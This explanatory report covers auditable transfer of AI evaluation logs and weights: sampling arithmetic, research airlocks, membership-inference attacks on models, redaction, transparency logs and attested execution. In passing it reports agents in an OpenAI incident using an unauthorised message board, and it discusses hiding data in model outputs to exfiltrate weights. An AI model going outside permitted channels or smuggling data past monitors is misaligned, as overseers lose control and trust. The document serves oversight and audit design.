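| Transcripts with an error, out of 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 299 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
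|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 294 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,590 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

Reading 299 transcripts in full would take one person about 660 hours, or four months. If all 299 are clean, the reviewer can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of all the transcripts contain an error, but that could still be dozens. This may be acceptable for grading mistakes but not for working passwords, because an intruder needs only one. Software therefore has to search every transcript for passwords.

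The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises every error. A reader who misses one error in five needs a sample of 373. Someone other than the reviewer should draw the sample, and only after the screening is finished. Otherwise, the reviewer could take more care over the transcripts that will be checked. If the sample contains an error, the team should correct the screening rule, screen the whole log again and draw a new sample.

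### The airlock in health research

Health researchers have dealt with a similar problem for years. A *trusted research environment* (TRE) is a secure computer system where approved researchers analyse confidential records, such as hospital data, without taking copies away. Staff check every file before it leaves, according to DARE UK, a British programme for research on sensitive data. Many people call this checkpoint an *airlock*.

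TREs commonly follow the "Five Safes", which require safe data, projects, people, settings and outputs. The airlock keeps outputs safe. For example, a checker might block a table showing that one person in a village has a rare disease, because neighbours could work out who it is.

Fixed rules for these checks work badly. Preen and colleagues give the example of a zero in a table. A zero showing that nobody in a region earns more than a certain amount reveals something about everyone there, but one showing that nobody born without an organ developed cancer in that organ reveals nothing. Their toolkit, SACRO, therefore lets researchers request an exception. They must show that the output is safe, that it matters and that the case is exceptional, and a human checker makes the final decision. Evaluation logs need similar judgement, since exploit code for a practice program may be harmless while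 similar code for a bank's software isn't.

Checking exports by hand can require a large staff. UK Biobank, which holds health data on half a million volunteers, has nearly 5,000 researchers using its platform each month. It estimates that manual checks would take about 80 full-time staff, so it has been developing an automated airlock instead. Before the airlock was ready, people exported records of individual participants, without names, and offered them for sale on the Chinese marketplace Xianyu. An oversight report from UK Biobank (2026) describes three such cases. In one, a temporary employee at a Chinese hospital had gained access through a registered researcher's account.

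Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* reports that UK Biobank then suspended access while it introduced a strict limit on file sizes, and that it planned to monitor exports daily. The research institute Health Data Research UK commented in *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* that UK Biobank's checks on outputs had lagged behind best practice, and that most secure environments for health data already had an airlock. The case is decent evidence that vetting people and securing the platform can't replace checking what leaves it.

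AI developers can copy the organisation of an airlock more easily than its tools. Tools such as SACRO check tables, plots and statistical models, whose risks statisticians understand well, whereas a transcript is free text. Incentives also differ, because the staff of a trusted research environment usually don't mind whether a drug works, but a developer reviewing its own log may care a great deal about the result.

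### How a trained model discloses its data

Researchers also want to take trained models out of TREs, and a checker can't read a model the way they would read a table. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) warns that a model isn't safe just because the checker sees nothing disclosive in it. The same is true of weights that a developer has fine-tuned on a hospital's records.

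A model can reveal its training data in several ways. Some simple types of model store training records as part of their structure. Language models can memorise passages and repeat them when prompted, so an evaluation log may also contain training data. *Machine learning models, trusted research environments and UK health data* notes that a dishonest researcher can also hide data in a model, and that some trained models may legally count as personal data.

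In a *membership inference* attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Models are often more confident about examples they were trained on. If a diagnostic model's confidence is 99% for one patient and about 80% for similar patients, the attacker may guess that the first patient's record was in the training data. If the model was trained only on people with a certain disease, a correct guess reveals that the patient has the disease. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* reports that such attacks were right 60–70% of the time against standard image classifiers, compared with 50% for random guessing.

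That average can understate the risk to some individuals. Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022), in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*, argue that TREs need to know the risk to the most exposed records. Their software, SACRO-ML, runs simulated attacks on a model before its release. When it tests whether an attacker could tell that a record was in the training data, it gives the simulated attacker more information than a real one would have, because nobody can predict which attacks people will invent after the release.

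SACRO-ML also tests *attribute inference*, in which the attacker knows most of a record and uses the model to fill in a missing value. Some correct guesses are harmless, since any useful model has learned general patterns. The software therefore compares records the model trained on with records it has never seen:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\text{share of training records guessed correctly}}{\text{share of unseen records guessed correctly}}$$

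If the attack works on 12% of the training records and 8% of records outside the training set, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests that the model is leaking details of its training data.

SACRO-ML grew partly out of GRAIMATTER, a British project that published draft recommendations in September 2022. *GRAIMATTER Green Paper* (Jefferson, Liley and colleagues) found that TREs had no mature controls for releasing trained models. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes 28 recommendations and assigns each to a specific role, such as the researcher or the TRE's operator. It also proposes scaling the checks to the likelihood of an attack and the sensitivity of the data.

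Some environments still refuse to release any model. As of May 2026, UK LLC, which provides access to data from long-running health studies, allowed no AI models in or out. That is a reasonable choice for models trained on very sensitive data. SACRO-ML's ready-made protections cover fairly simple classifiers and ordinary neural networks, so a good result from it would be weak evidence about a model with a trillion parameters.

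### A governed egress pipeline

Evaluators who study a model's internals want different outputs, such as activations. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a system that would control evaluators' access to those internals. Its abstract lists three components. Confidential computing, the technology behind TEEs, protects the model while it runs. A standard interface gives the evaluator analytical signals without the raw parameters. A *governed egress pipeline* controls what leaves, to limit how much of the model anyone could extract.

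A size limit could handle part of this review. Suppose one layer of a model produces 10,000 activations per token, at two bytes each. A 200 kB transcript has roughly 44,000 tokens, so its activations from that layer alone would take up 880 MB, 4,400 times the size of the text. The accuracy of a lie detector trained on those activations is a single number, so a limit of a few kilobytes would allow its release while blocking the activations. The limit would have to apply to the total across all requests.

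Reviewers can't rely on size alone, since even a short output may reveal a trade secret. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) recommends strict permissions for each role and a permanent record of who accessed what.

The ICML proposal is still a design. According to its abstract, the confidential-computing hardware is ready for production, but someone still has to build and test the interface for evaluators. The hardware claim also seems a little optimistic, given the physical attacks on TEEs. Neither double-blind pilot involved a model's internals, so the pilots leave these questions open. More generally, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what organisations have put in place.

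### What OpenAI shared with METR

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examines OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, gives an unusually detailed public account of log sharing. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI attested that it had redacted nothing, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction.

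The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data, so the result depended partly on how OpenAI selected it. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. OpenAI found this second set with a simple search for agents that had used a particular unauthorised message board.

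METR tested whether this set was complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. That is about as much as the sample could support, since even 100 matches out of 100 would only give 95% confidence that the figure was above 97%. Many transcripts also lacked small portions, so METR put its actual coverage at a bit over 90%. The test relied on the message board as a separate record of the same events, so a recipient who gets only transcripts can't run it.

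OpenAI had much more control over what the public saw. The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their public report. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 extracts of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased others inside curly brackets to distinguish them from quotations.

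OpenAI also withheld figures on transcript length, some context on how it had trained and used the main model, details of how often the agents' containers reset, and the names of some outside services. One agent's chosen name apparently revealed something confidential, so the report replaces part of it with "[big]". METR says it may have rounded the number of resets in a way it chose not to describe, which is a sensible precaution against readers working out the true figure.

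*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agreed scope also left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. A narrow scope can keep as much from the public as redaction does. Readers at least know the limits here because the investigators had secured the right to publish them.

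### When redaction hides a bad result

Evaluators have good reason to worry about redaction. Suppose the model broke a serious rule in 50 of the 10,000 transcripts, and all 50 are among the 200 that the developer withheld. The evaluators in London could read all 9,800 transcripts they received and find no violations. Their conclusion would be badly wrong even if the developer had a valid reason to withhold each of the 200.

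Developers and governments also have good reasons to withhold material, since published reasoning helps rivals and published sandbox settings help attackers. A government may need to withhold a result that shows how to build a weapon or reveals which weaknesses its own agencies are looking for. Another, more practical argument is that developers will stop inviting outsiders if they can't protect their secrets. METR admits that this concern affected some of its judgement calls on drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Its admission suggests that an investigator who depends on invitations is not fully independent.

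The two sides' interests are often compatible, because the secret is usually the method, while the public mainly needs the result. A developer can remove the steps of a pathogen procedure and still disclose that the model produced one that experts judged workable. The evaluator's complaint is strongest when the developer deletes a passage for commercial reasons and that passage would change the conclusion. A government can occasionally argue that the result itself is dangerous to disclose, but it should then have to convince someone outside the agency that ran the test.

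An independent reviewer who sees both the redacted and unredacted versions can resolve many of these disputes. METR (2025) read both drafts of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models, and judged the redactions accurately marked and, on balance, justified. METR also said that parts of Anthropic's reasoning might be overconfident, which makes its approval of the redactions more credible.

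METR has since put a short statement on redactions at the top of its reports. The one in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and says that none of them removed anything important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. In the Hugging Face report, the statement also had to indicate whether OpenAI had removed something important that the two sides couldn't agree how to describe. This lets the reviewer object publicly without revealing what was removed. A contract should explicitly protect that right, and the developer should have no veto over the statement.

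A list of what was removed is even more useful. When a reader asked about METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Sato, a METR staff member, replied that the redactions covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of reasoning, and context around an interim report. He added that none had affected the conclusions. Readers can't verify that claim, but the list lets them judge whether the missing extracts of reasoning might matter to them.

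A reviewer with access to both versions still sees only what the developer provides. The reviewer can check a random sample of the deletions, using the same arithmetic as before, and use cryptographic methods to confirm that the redacted copy matches the original. Neither check reveals a transcript that the developer left out of both versions. An investigator with legal power to demand records, as plane crash investigators have, would be better able to find such omissions. A reviewer of classified logs needs a security clearance and should not report to the agency whose results are under review.

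Many reasons for redaction also expire. A cancelled password is worthless, a patched vulnerability is much less dangerous, and details of a two-year-old model may no longer help a rival. The sender should therefore set a review date for each category of redaction and, on that date, restore whatever no longer needs protection.

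## Keeping a record that outsiders can audit

A sender can restore a redacted passage years later only if it kept the original, and a sceptical reader will want evidence that the original hasn't changed since. An auditor who later checks other facts about a transfer, such as who approved it and how much data left, likewise needs records that the sender could not have secretly rewritten, and some measurements that the sender did not make.

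### The transfer record

The approval sheet gives permission for a transfer, and the transfer manifest lists the files. A *transfer record* connects both to what happened at the boundary. For the log going to London, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | 0147, in a series without gaps |
| What left | 9,800 of 10,000 transcripts; 200 held back |
| Size | 1,960,000,000 bytes, and the exact size after encryption |
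| Hash | Root hash from the transfer manifest |
| Approvals | Signatures of the content reviewer and the security officer over that root hash, with times |
| Authority | Section and version of the company's release policy; the export lawyer's finding that no licence is necessary |
| Route | Serial number of the one-way link, its settings and the outbound cap |
| Time | Start and finish, from the boundary device's clock |
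| Bytes counted | The device's reading before and after |
| Recipient's confirmation | Result, time, signature and the path it took |
| Exceptions | Failed attempts, repeated files, changes of plan |

A cancelled transfer keeps its number, so a gap in the series always means a record is missing. For a classified network, the authority field would name the official who authorized the transfer and the rule they acted under. For the weights going to Singapore, the route field would give the disk's serial number and the couriers' names.

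The people who approve a transfer shouldn't be able to fill in every field of its record. The device should log the byte counts automatically, and the recipient should sign the confirmation.

### Getting a confirmation back

A data diode can't carry the recipient's confirmation back into the secured environment. The simplest solution is to keep the shared part of the record outside that environment, on an ordinary office network, where the recipient can add its confirmation.

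A careless recipient could confirm a file it never fully received by copying the hash from the manifest. The sender can prevent this with a challenge:

1. Before the transfer, staff inside pick a random number $r$ and compute $H(r \,\|\, F)$, the hash of that number followed by the file.
2. They send the number and the answer out to a records officer, who keeps both from the recipient.
3. The file and its manifest leave through the diode.
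4. Once the file should have arrived, the officer sends $r$ to the recipient over a separate network.
5. The recipient computes the same hash, signs the answer and returns it to the officer, who compares the two answers and completes the record.
6. The officer tells the staff inside only "complete" or "incomplete", so at most one bit of information goes back in.

The random number has to come before the file. If it came after it, a recipient could hash the file once, save the intermediate result, delete the file and still answer correctly. If no answer arrives by the deadline, the officer should enter "unconfirmed" rather than "failed", because the file may have arrived and the reply been lost.

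### How a transparency log works

Unlike an ordinary database, where an administrator can change old entries, a *transparency log* is an append-only record that lets those who check it detect any change its operator makes to past entries. It uses a hash tree like the one that can locate a damaged piece of the weights, but this tree grows as entries are added.

Suppose a log holds four transfer records with hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$. Its root is

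$$R_4 = H\big(H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2) \,\|\, H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4)\big)$$

When two more records arrive, the operator hashes them as a pair and joins the result to the old root:

$$R_6 = H\big(R_4 \,\|\, H(h_5 \,\|\, h_6)\big)$$

The operator signs the new root together with the time and the number of entries, then publishes it.

Suppose the evaluator in London holds the third record and wants proof that the log includes it. The operator sends three hashes: $h_4$, $H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2)$ and $H(h_5 \,\|\, h_6)$. The evaluator hashes its own record, combines the result with these in order and checks that it reaches the signed root. For a log of 2,000 records, which is ten years of transfers at 200 a year, the proof needs at most 11 hashes, or 352 bytes. The evaluator learns nothing about the contents of the other records.

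An auditor who saved $R_4$ last month can also check that nobody has rewritten the first four records since. The operator sends a single hash, $H(h_5 \,\|\, h_6)$. The auditor hashes the saved $R_4$ together with it and should get $R_6$. If the operator had altered the second record, the first four records would have a different root, and the operator could not find a hash that connects the saved root to the new one. Other log sizes need a few more hashes, but the reasoning is the same.

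These proofs still leave the operator one way to cheat. It could keep two trees, show the regulator the one that includes record 0147, and show everyone else the one that doesn't. Each tree would pass every check run by people who see only that tree.

Independent *witnesses* make this much harder. A witness remembers the last root it signed, and signs a new one only after receiving proof that the new tree extends the old one. Recipients then reject any root without enough witness signatures. If there are $n$ witnesses and a root needs $k$ signatures, then at least

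$$2k - n$$

witnesses must sign both of two conflicting roots, which an honest witness would never do. With five witnesses and three required signatures, one corrupt witness could be enough. With four required, three would have to be corrupt, and the log would still work if one witness were offline. A rival developer might be a good witness, since it has little reason to help with a cover-up and sees only hashes.

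The records contain names and security settings, so each log entry should be a hash of a record and a random number. The number and timing of entries can still be revealing. A sudden run of transfers might indicate an upcoming launch, so a developer may prefer to add entries in daily batches.

### Certificate Transparency and SCITT

The best-known transparency logs record website certificates. A browser uses a certificate to check that it has reached the real site. If one of the authorities that issue certificates makes a mistake or is hacked, hundreds of sites could be at risk. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued themselves a certificate for Google's sites, and somebody used it to spy on people in Iran.

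Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, so site owners can watch for any they didn't request. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, states the intention that browsers would eventually refuse certificates missing from the logs, which would force certificate authorities to log everything they issue. Major browsers now do this. When an authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed timestamp as a promise to include it. According to the draft, anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate was included. If the log can't supply the proof, that is evidence against its operator.

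Version 2.0 formally replaced the original specification but has only experimental status, and the logs that browsers rely on mostly still follow the earlier design. An organisation building a log for transfers would do better to look at newer work on supply chains.

That work is called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT). The sender signs a statement about an item, such as a model file, and submits it to a *transparency service*. The service checks the statement against its registration rules, adds it to a log and returns a *receipt*, which is a signed proof that the log includes the statement. Anyone who has the statement and the receipt can check both without contacting the service, so the method suits an isolated site. Despite its name, a SCITT receipt is not evidence that a file reached its recipient.

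*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2025) is the last draft of SCITT's overall design. The design became RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard, in June 2026 (IETF, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*). In late July, the programming interface specification was still in the publication queue, and the IETF had not yet approved one of the receipt formats. A company can therefore design its records around SCITT now, but it may have to adjust its software.

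The IETF introduction to the design explains that the standard covers signed statements with a single issuer. A transfer needs several people's signatures, so the developer and the recipient should each register their own statement and include the transfer's record number in it. A statement of dispatch without a matching statement of arrival would then be easy to find.

### Committing to a log before redacting it

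A developer can also use a hash tree to prove that a redacted log came from a particular original. It has to prepare this before anyone starts redacting:

1. Inside the secured environment, software divides each transcript into short passages.
2. It picks a separate random number $r_i$ for each passage $m_i$ and computes $c_i = H(r_i \,\|\, m_i)$.
3. It builds a tree from all these hashes, and the developer registers the root in a transparency log. This root is a *commitment* to the full log.
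4. After content review, the developer sends the recipient the approved passages with their random numbers. For each withheld passage, it sends only $c_i$.
5. The recipient hashes the passages it can read, adds the hashes for those it can't, and rebuilds the tree. If the root matches the registered one, the visible passages are genuine and in their original places.

If the developer later shows a regulator a withheld passage and its random number, the regulator can check them against the same root, so the developer can't substitute a milder passage.

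The random numbers are necessary because many redacted items are short. If a transcript's verdict is either "pass" or "fail", a reader could hash both words and see which one matches the plain hash of the verdict. If an unknown 32-byte random number is put in front of the verdict before hashing, the reader has no practical way to test a guess.

For the example log, 50 passages per transcript would make 500,000 passages, and their random numbers would add only 16 MB to the 2 GB. The 200 withheld transcripts would need only one hash each, because the tree combines each transcript's passages into a single hash. If the developer lost the random numbers, it could no longer prove anything about the passages it withheld. Software that changes a transcript's spacing or character encoding would also break the proof, so the sender has to release exactly the bytes it hashed.

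The recipient can count what the developer withheld, but can't tell whether the original log was complete when the developer registered it. If the model ran the whole test five times, the developer could register only the best run. The developer can partly address this by registering the test plan beforehand, with the number of tasks and a number for each run, and having the test software register every transcript as soon as it finishes. An abandoned run would then appear in the record as started but not finished.

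### Why the device counted 2.3 GB

If the boundary device counts 2.3 GB going out in one day and that day's approved manifests total 2.0 GB, an auditor has to account for the other 300 MB.

| Possible explanation | What it would add | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Packet headers | 66 MB, at 46 bytes for each 1,400-byte packet | Count the packets |
| Repair data | 250 MB, at 16 repair packets per 128 data packets | Recompute the repair packets from the finished file |
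| Different units | 147 MB, if the manifests count a gigabyte as $2^{30}$ bytes | Use exact byte counts |
| A failed attempt | Whatever left before the transfer stopped | Compare the device's times with the exceptions field |
| A transfer that ran past midnight | The part that belongs to another day | Read the counter at the start and end of each transfer |
| An unapproved file, or an intruder | Up to the whole 300 MB | Examine the sending machine and everything the receiving machine got |

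An explanation should predict the right amount. With the repair data in the table, the two manifested gigabytes become 2.25 GB, and headers on all the packets raise the total to

$$2.25 \times \frac{1446}{1400} \approx 2.32 \text{ GB}$$

This matches the device's reading. If the link had added only 1% repair data, the same calculation would give 2.09 GB and leave over 200 MB unexplained. The auditor should therefore take the link's settings from the transfer record, which was made before anyone knew there was a gap to explain.

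Auditors should compare the device's count with the size of the files as sent, after compression and encryption. Comparing it with the original file size can hide extra data. Suppose the device counts 2.3 GB during a transfer of files that were originally 2 GB. The gap looks small, but if the sender compressed the files fourfold, they took up only 0.5 GB and the device should have counted about 0.6 GB. That leaves about 1.7 GB unexplained.

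At 300 MB a day, a thief would need about nine years to remove the 1 TB weights, so they would more likely take something smaller. 300 MB could hold 1,500 unapproved transcripts, or an adapter containing the developer's latest improvements. Until someone finds the cause, staff should close the link, preserve the data on both machines and leave the counter unchanged.

The totals can match even if someone replaces the approved log with stolen data of the same size, though the recipient would then answer the challenge incorrectly. A reading below the manifests' total also needs an explanation, since an approved file may have left by another route.

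### Transfers that nobody enters

A transparency log can prove what people entered, but not that they entered everything. If an engineer carries the weights out on a disk without logging it, every proof of inclusion will still pass, and every witness will still honestly sign the next root.

Making unlogged files useless to honest people can close some of this gap. If the boundary device opens only for a manifest with proof of inclusion in the log, and recipients refuse any file without that proof, staff can't skip the record to save time. Browsers put pressure on certificate authorities in the same way. These checks have no effect on a thief, who doesn't need the recipient to accept the file.

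To find an unrecorded transfer, an auditor needs evidence kept for other reasons, such as the device's byte counts, purchase records for disks, or door logs. METR used the same approach when it compared OpenAI's transcripts with a message board the agents had written to. The more of this evidence comes from people outside the transfer team, the harder it is for one person to falsify all of it.

Employees can also provide evidence. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars frontier developers from stopping certain employees from telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such concerns internally. A technician who saw an unrecorded disk leave could be more useful to an investigator than any log, but the law would protect the technician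 only if the incident met its conditions.

### What the law requires developers to keep

The laws on frontier models require developers to keep far fewer records than an auditor would want. None of the four texts below expressly requires developers to keep complete evaluation transcripts or records of their transfers.

| Text | What to keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation; a non-EU developer's representative keeps a copy | Ten years from the model's release on the EU market, for the representative's copy |
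| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Model documentation | At least ten years |
| California's SB 53 | The unredacted version of anything redacted in a required publication | Five years |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same as in California | Five years |

The AI Act's ten-year period for keeping documentation applies only to the representative that a developer outside the EU must appoint, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54*. Developers themselves must maintain technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request, but the European Commission's *Article 53*, which sets out this duty, does not include the ten-year period. The Code of Practice extends the period to all signatories, who agree to store their model documentation securely for at least ten years and provide it to the EU's AI Office on request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of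 the Code of Practice*.

For the most capable models, the documentation must also describe the developer's evaluations and their results. Emerging Technology Observatory's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* notes that the code covers this separately, in Measure 10.1 of its safety and security chapter. But a good description of a test can be only a few pages long, so it can't replace the 10,000 transcripts.

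The California and New York laws use almost identical wording on redactions. A developer may remove material from a required publication to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Neither law specifies when the five years begin, so a cautious developer would count from the date it last published the document.

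The first version of New York's act, which the governor signed in December 2025, was stricter. It would have required developers to retain detailed test results, and large developers to keep the unredacted safety protocol for as long as they deployed the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that version with one that drops the duty to retain test results. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Compliance guides from early 2026 may still describe the old duties.

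The amended act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its list of violations includes missing publications, false statements, unreported incidents and a large developer's failure to follow its own published framework, but not failure to keep records. This gives companies a reason to promise little, since a developer that promises in its framework to keep transfer records would face a penalty for breaking the promise, while one that promises nothing might not.

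The deadlines for reporting incidents differ much more:

| Text | Ordinary deadline for a critical safety incident | If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours |
| New York | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that one occurred | 24 hours |

Under both state laws, unauthorised access to model weights or their theft is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, or if the event meets another part of the definition. If someone copied the Singapore disk and nobody had yet come to harm, the developer might not have to report it in either state. The EU code is stricter. Under the safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including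 theft of a model's weights, within five days of learning of them.

Sending weights to an outside evaluator doesn't trigger the transparency reports that California and New York require, because both states' laws exclude access that is mainly for evaluation from their definition of deployment. Large developers do have to send each state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule in California, but needs the state's agreement in New York. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York's current guidance sets quarterly deadlines and directs large developers to register by 1 January.

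Most of this information won't reach the public. Both states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public-records laws. Starting in 2028, New York's new AI office will publish an annual report with anonymised totals. Illinois may give outsiders slightly more assurance because its SB 315 adds independent audits from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

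A developer would be wise to keep its transfer records, original logs and commitment numbers for ten years, even if the required minimum is shorter. At 200 logs a year and 2 GB each, this takes 4 TB, which fits on one ordinary disk, plus backups. A stronger objection than storage is that the archive would contain ten years of working exploits and other hazardous material. It should therefore stay in the secured environment, and staff could destroy the most dangerous passages before the ten years are up if they record what they destroyed and who agreed.

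### Verification between states

Governments that agree to limit AI development would face missing entries on a much larger scale. A state could keep perfect records for ten declared data centres and train a forbidden model in an undeclared one.

Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed a system for this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which takes its title from a Google DeepMind language model. It has three parts:

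1. Software built into AI chips occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, in a form that an inspector can check later. A hash is enough if the developer keeps the weights themselves.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data and settings. An inspector who finds a snapshot on a chip can ask for the run that produced it, then repeat parts of the training to see whether the record is true.
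3. Governments track the supply of advanced chips, so that nobody can gather a large number outside the system.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a forbidden run used 1% of a country's registered chips, a random sample of 299 would have a 95% chance of including at least one chip from that run, by the same arithmetic as for transcripts. Sampling can't detect chips that were never registered, which is why the third part matters. Inspectors would also need a way to work without exposing the weights, because a state won't hand its best model to a rival's inspectors.

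A developer could also falsify the training record. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed tests that use a model's tendency to fit recently seen examples unusually well. If a developer claims to have trained on certain data just before saving a version of the model, that version should fit those data unusually well. The tests make a training record harder to fake, but they can't rule out every forgery.

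In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually use these layers to verify rules on large-scale AI development and deployment, but that many of the technologies still need to be built or seriously tested. They also warn that the system would need safeguards against abuse. Later in 2025, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* applied a related idea inside a single data centre, by rechecking a model's recorded answers for hidden data.

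The value of six layers depends on how independent they are. If each had a 50% chance of missing a violation, and the failures were unrelated, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. But an undeclared data centre full of unregistered chips would defeat all three hardware layers. The other three would then all miss it 12.5% of the time, and perhaps more often in a country where informants risk prison. States that want such an agreement soon should therefore put at least as much effort into protecting informants as into designing chips.

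## Verifying outputs after they leave

A signed transfer manifest shows who sent a log and that nobody has changed it since, but a developer can validly sign text that a different model wrote. The evaluator in London therefore also needs evidence that the stated version of the model produced the transcripts. The developer needs to know whether the transcripts carried hidden data out, because a compromised server can put it in ordinary-looking answers.

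An evaluator can get evidence about the model in three ways. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can sign a statement of what it ran, a trusted machine can repeat the work, or the developer can supply a mathematical proof. These methods differ enormously in the resources they require and in whom the evaluator has to trust.

### Attested execution

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol that uses TEEs to attach evidence to test results and to later answers. It has three stages:

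1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the TEE that will run the test, the developer first has a TEE quantize it. That TEE signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the smaller version.
2. **Audit.** The developer and the evaluator check the TEE's attestation, then send in the encrypted model and the encrypted test. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement that ties the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions to one overall result. The statement goes into a transparency log.
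3. **Use.** A TEE that serves the model compares the model's hash with the audited one and stops if they differ. It signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the audit result.

This also catches honest mistakes, such as a developer deploying the wrong version. But the signature covers the whole answer, so it no longer matches once a reviewer redacts anything. For logs that will need redaction, the TEE should sign the root of a hash tree over short passages instead.

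Schnabl and colleagues treat a test of the quantized model as a valid approximation of a test of the original, but the attestation from the preparation stage shows only how the quantized model was made. In their trial, the quantized model answered 51.4% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A less compressed copy on a graphics processor (GPU) scored 58.9%, though it also had a different context size.

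The trial used Llama 3.1 8B, rounded to four bits per parameter, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These ran on ordinary processors without GPUs, which made the work slow and expensive:

| Machine | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor with the enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor without it | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU without an enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

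According to the paper's introduction, the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that figure matches the processor without the enclave. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much. One such machine would need more than seven years to write the example log's 440 million tokens.

Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs that support TEEs to cut the overhead to about five times. Google's pilot in August 2026 showed that a TEE can run a commercial model, but the announcement gave neither the cost nor the model's size. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting co-hosted by the research organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, describes current systems as generally unsuitable for practical large-scale use of models whose weights take up several terabytes.

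As with any TEE, the evaluator has to trust the hardware maker and trust that its attestation keys are still secret. The two sides could run the same audit on several makers' hardware, so each reader can choose which maker's signature to trust. But the weights and questions would then be in several TEEs, and a fault in any one could expose both.

### Why identical runs differ

Repeating the work sounds simpler, but a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. It writes one token at a time. For each position it computes a score, called a *logit*, for every possible next token, and then chooses partly at random. Many programs do this by adding a random number to each logit and taking the highest total:

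$$t = \arg\max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $g_i$ is its random number and $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much the randomness matters. A *seed* determines all the random numbers, so two runs with the same seed should choose the same tokens.

The same model can produce different logits for the same input, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order of addition. For example, if a computer that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and the same happens when it adds another 0.4. If it first adds the two small numbers to get 0.8, the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A GPU adds thousands of numbers for each logit, in an order that can depend on the chip, the software and how many other users' requests it is handling. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token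 through only some parts of its network, the same factors can also change which parts a token passes through.

The rounding differences are tiny and usually have no effect, but they can change the output when two tokens are almost tied. If "agree" has a total of 3.52 and "consent" has 3.51, a rounding difference of 0.02 can reverse their order. The two runs may then diverge, because every later token depends on the earlier ones.

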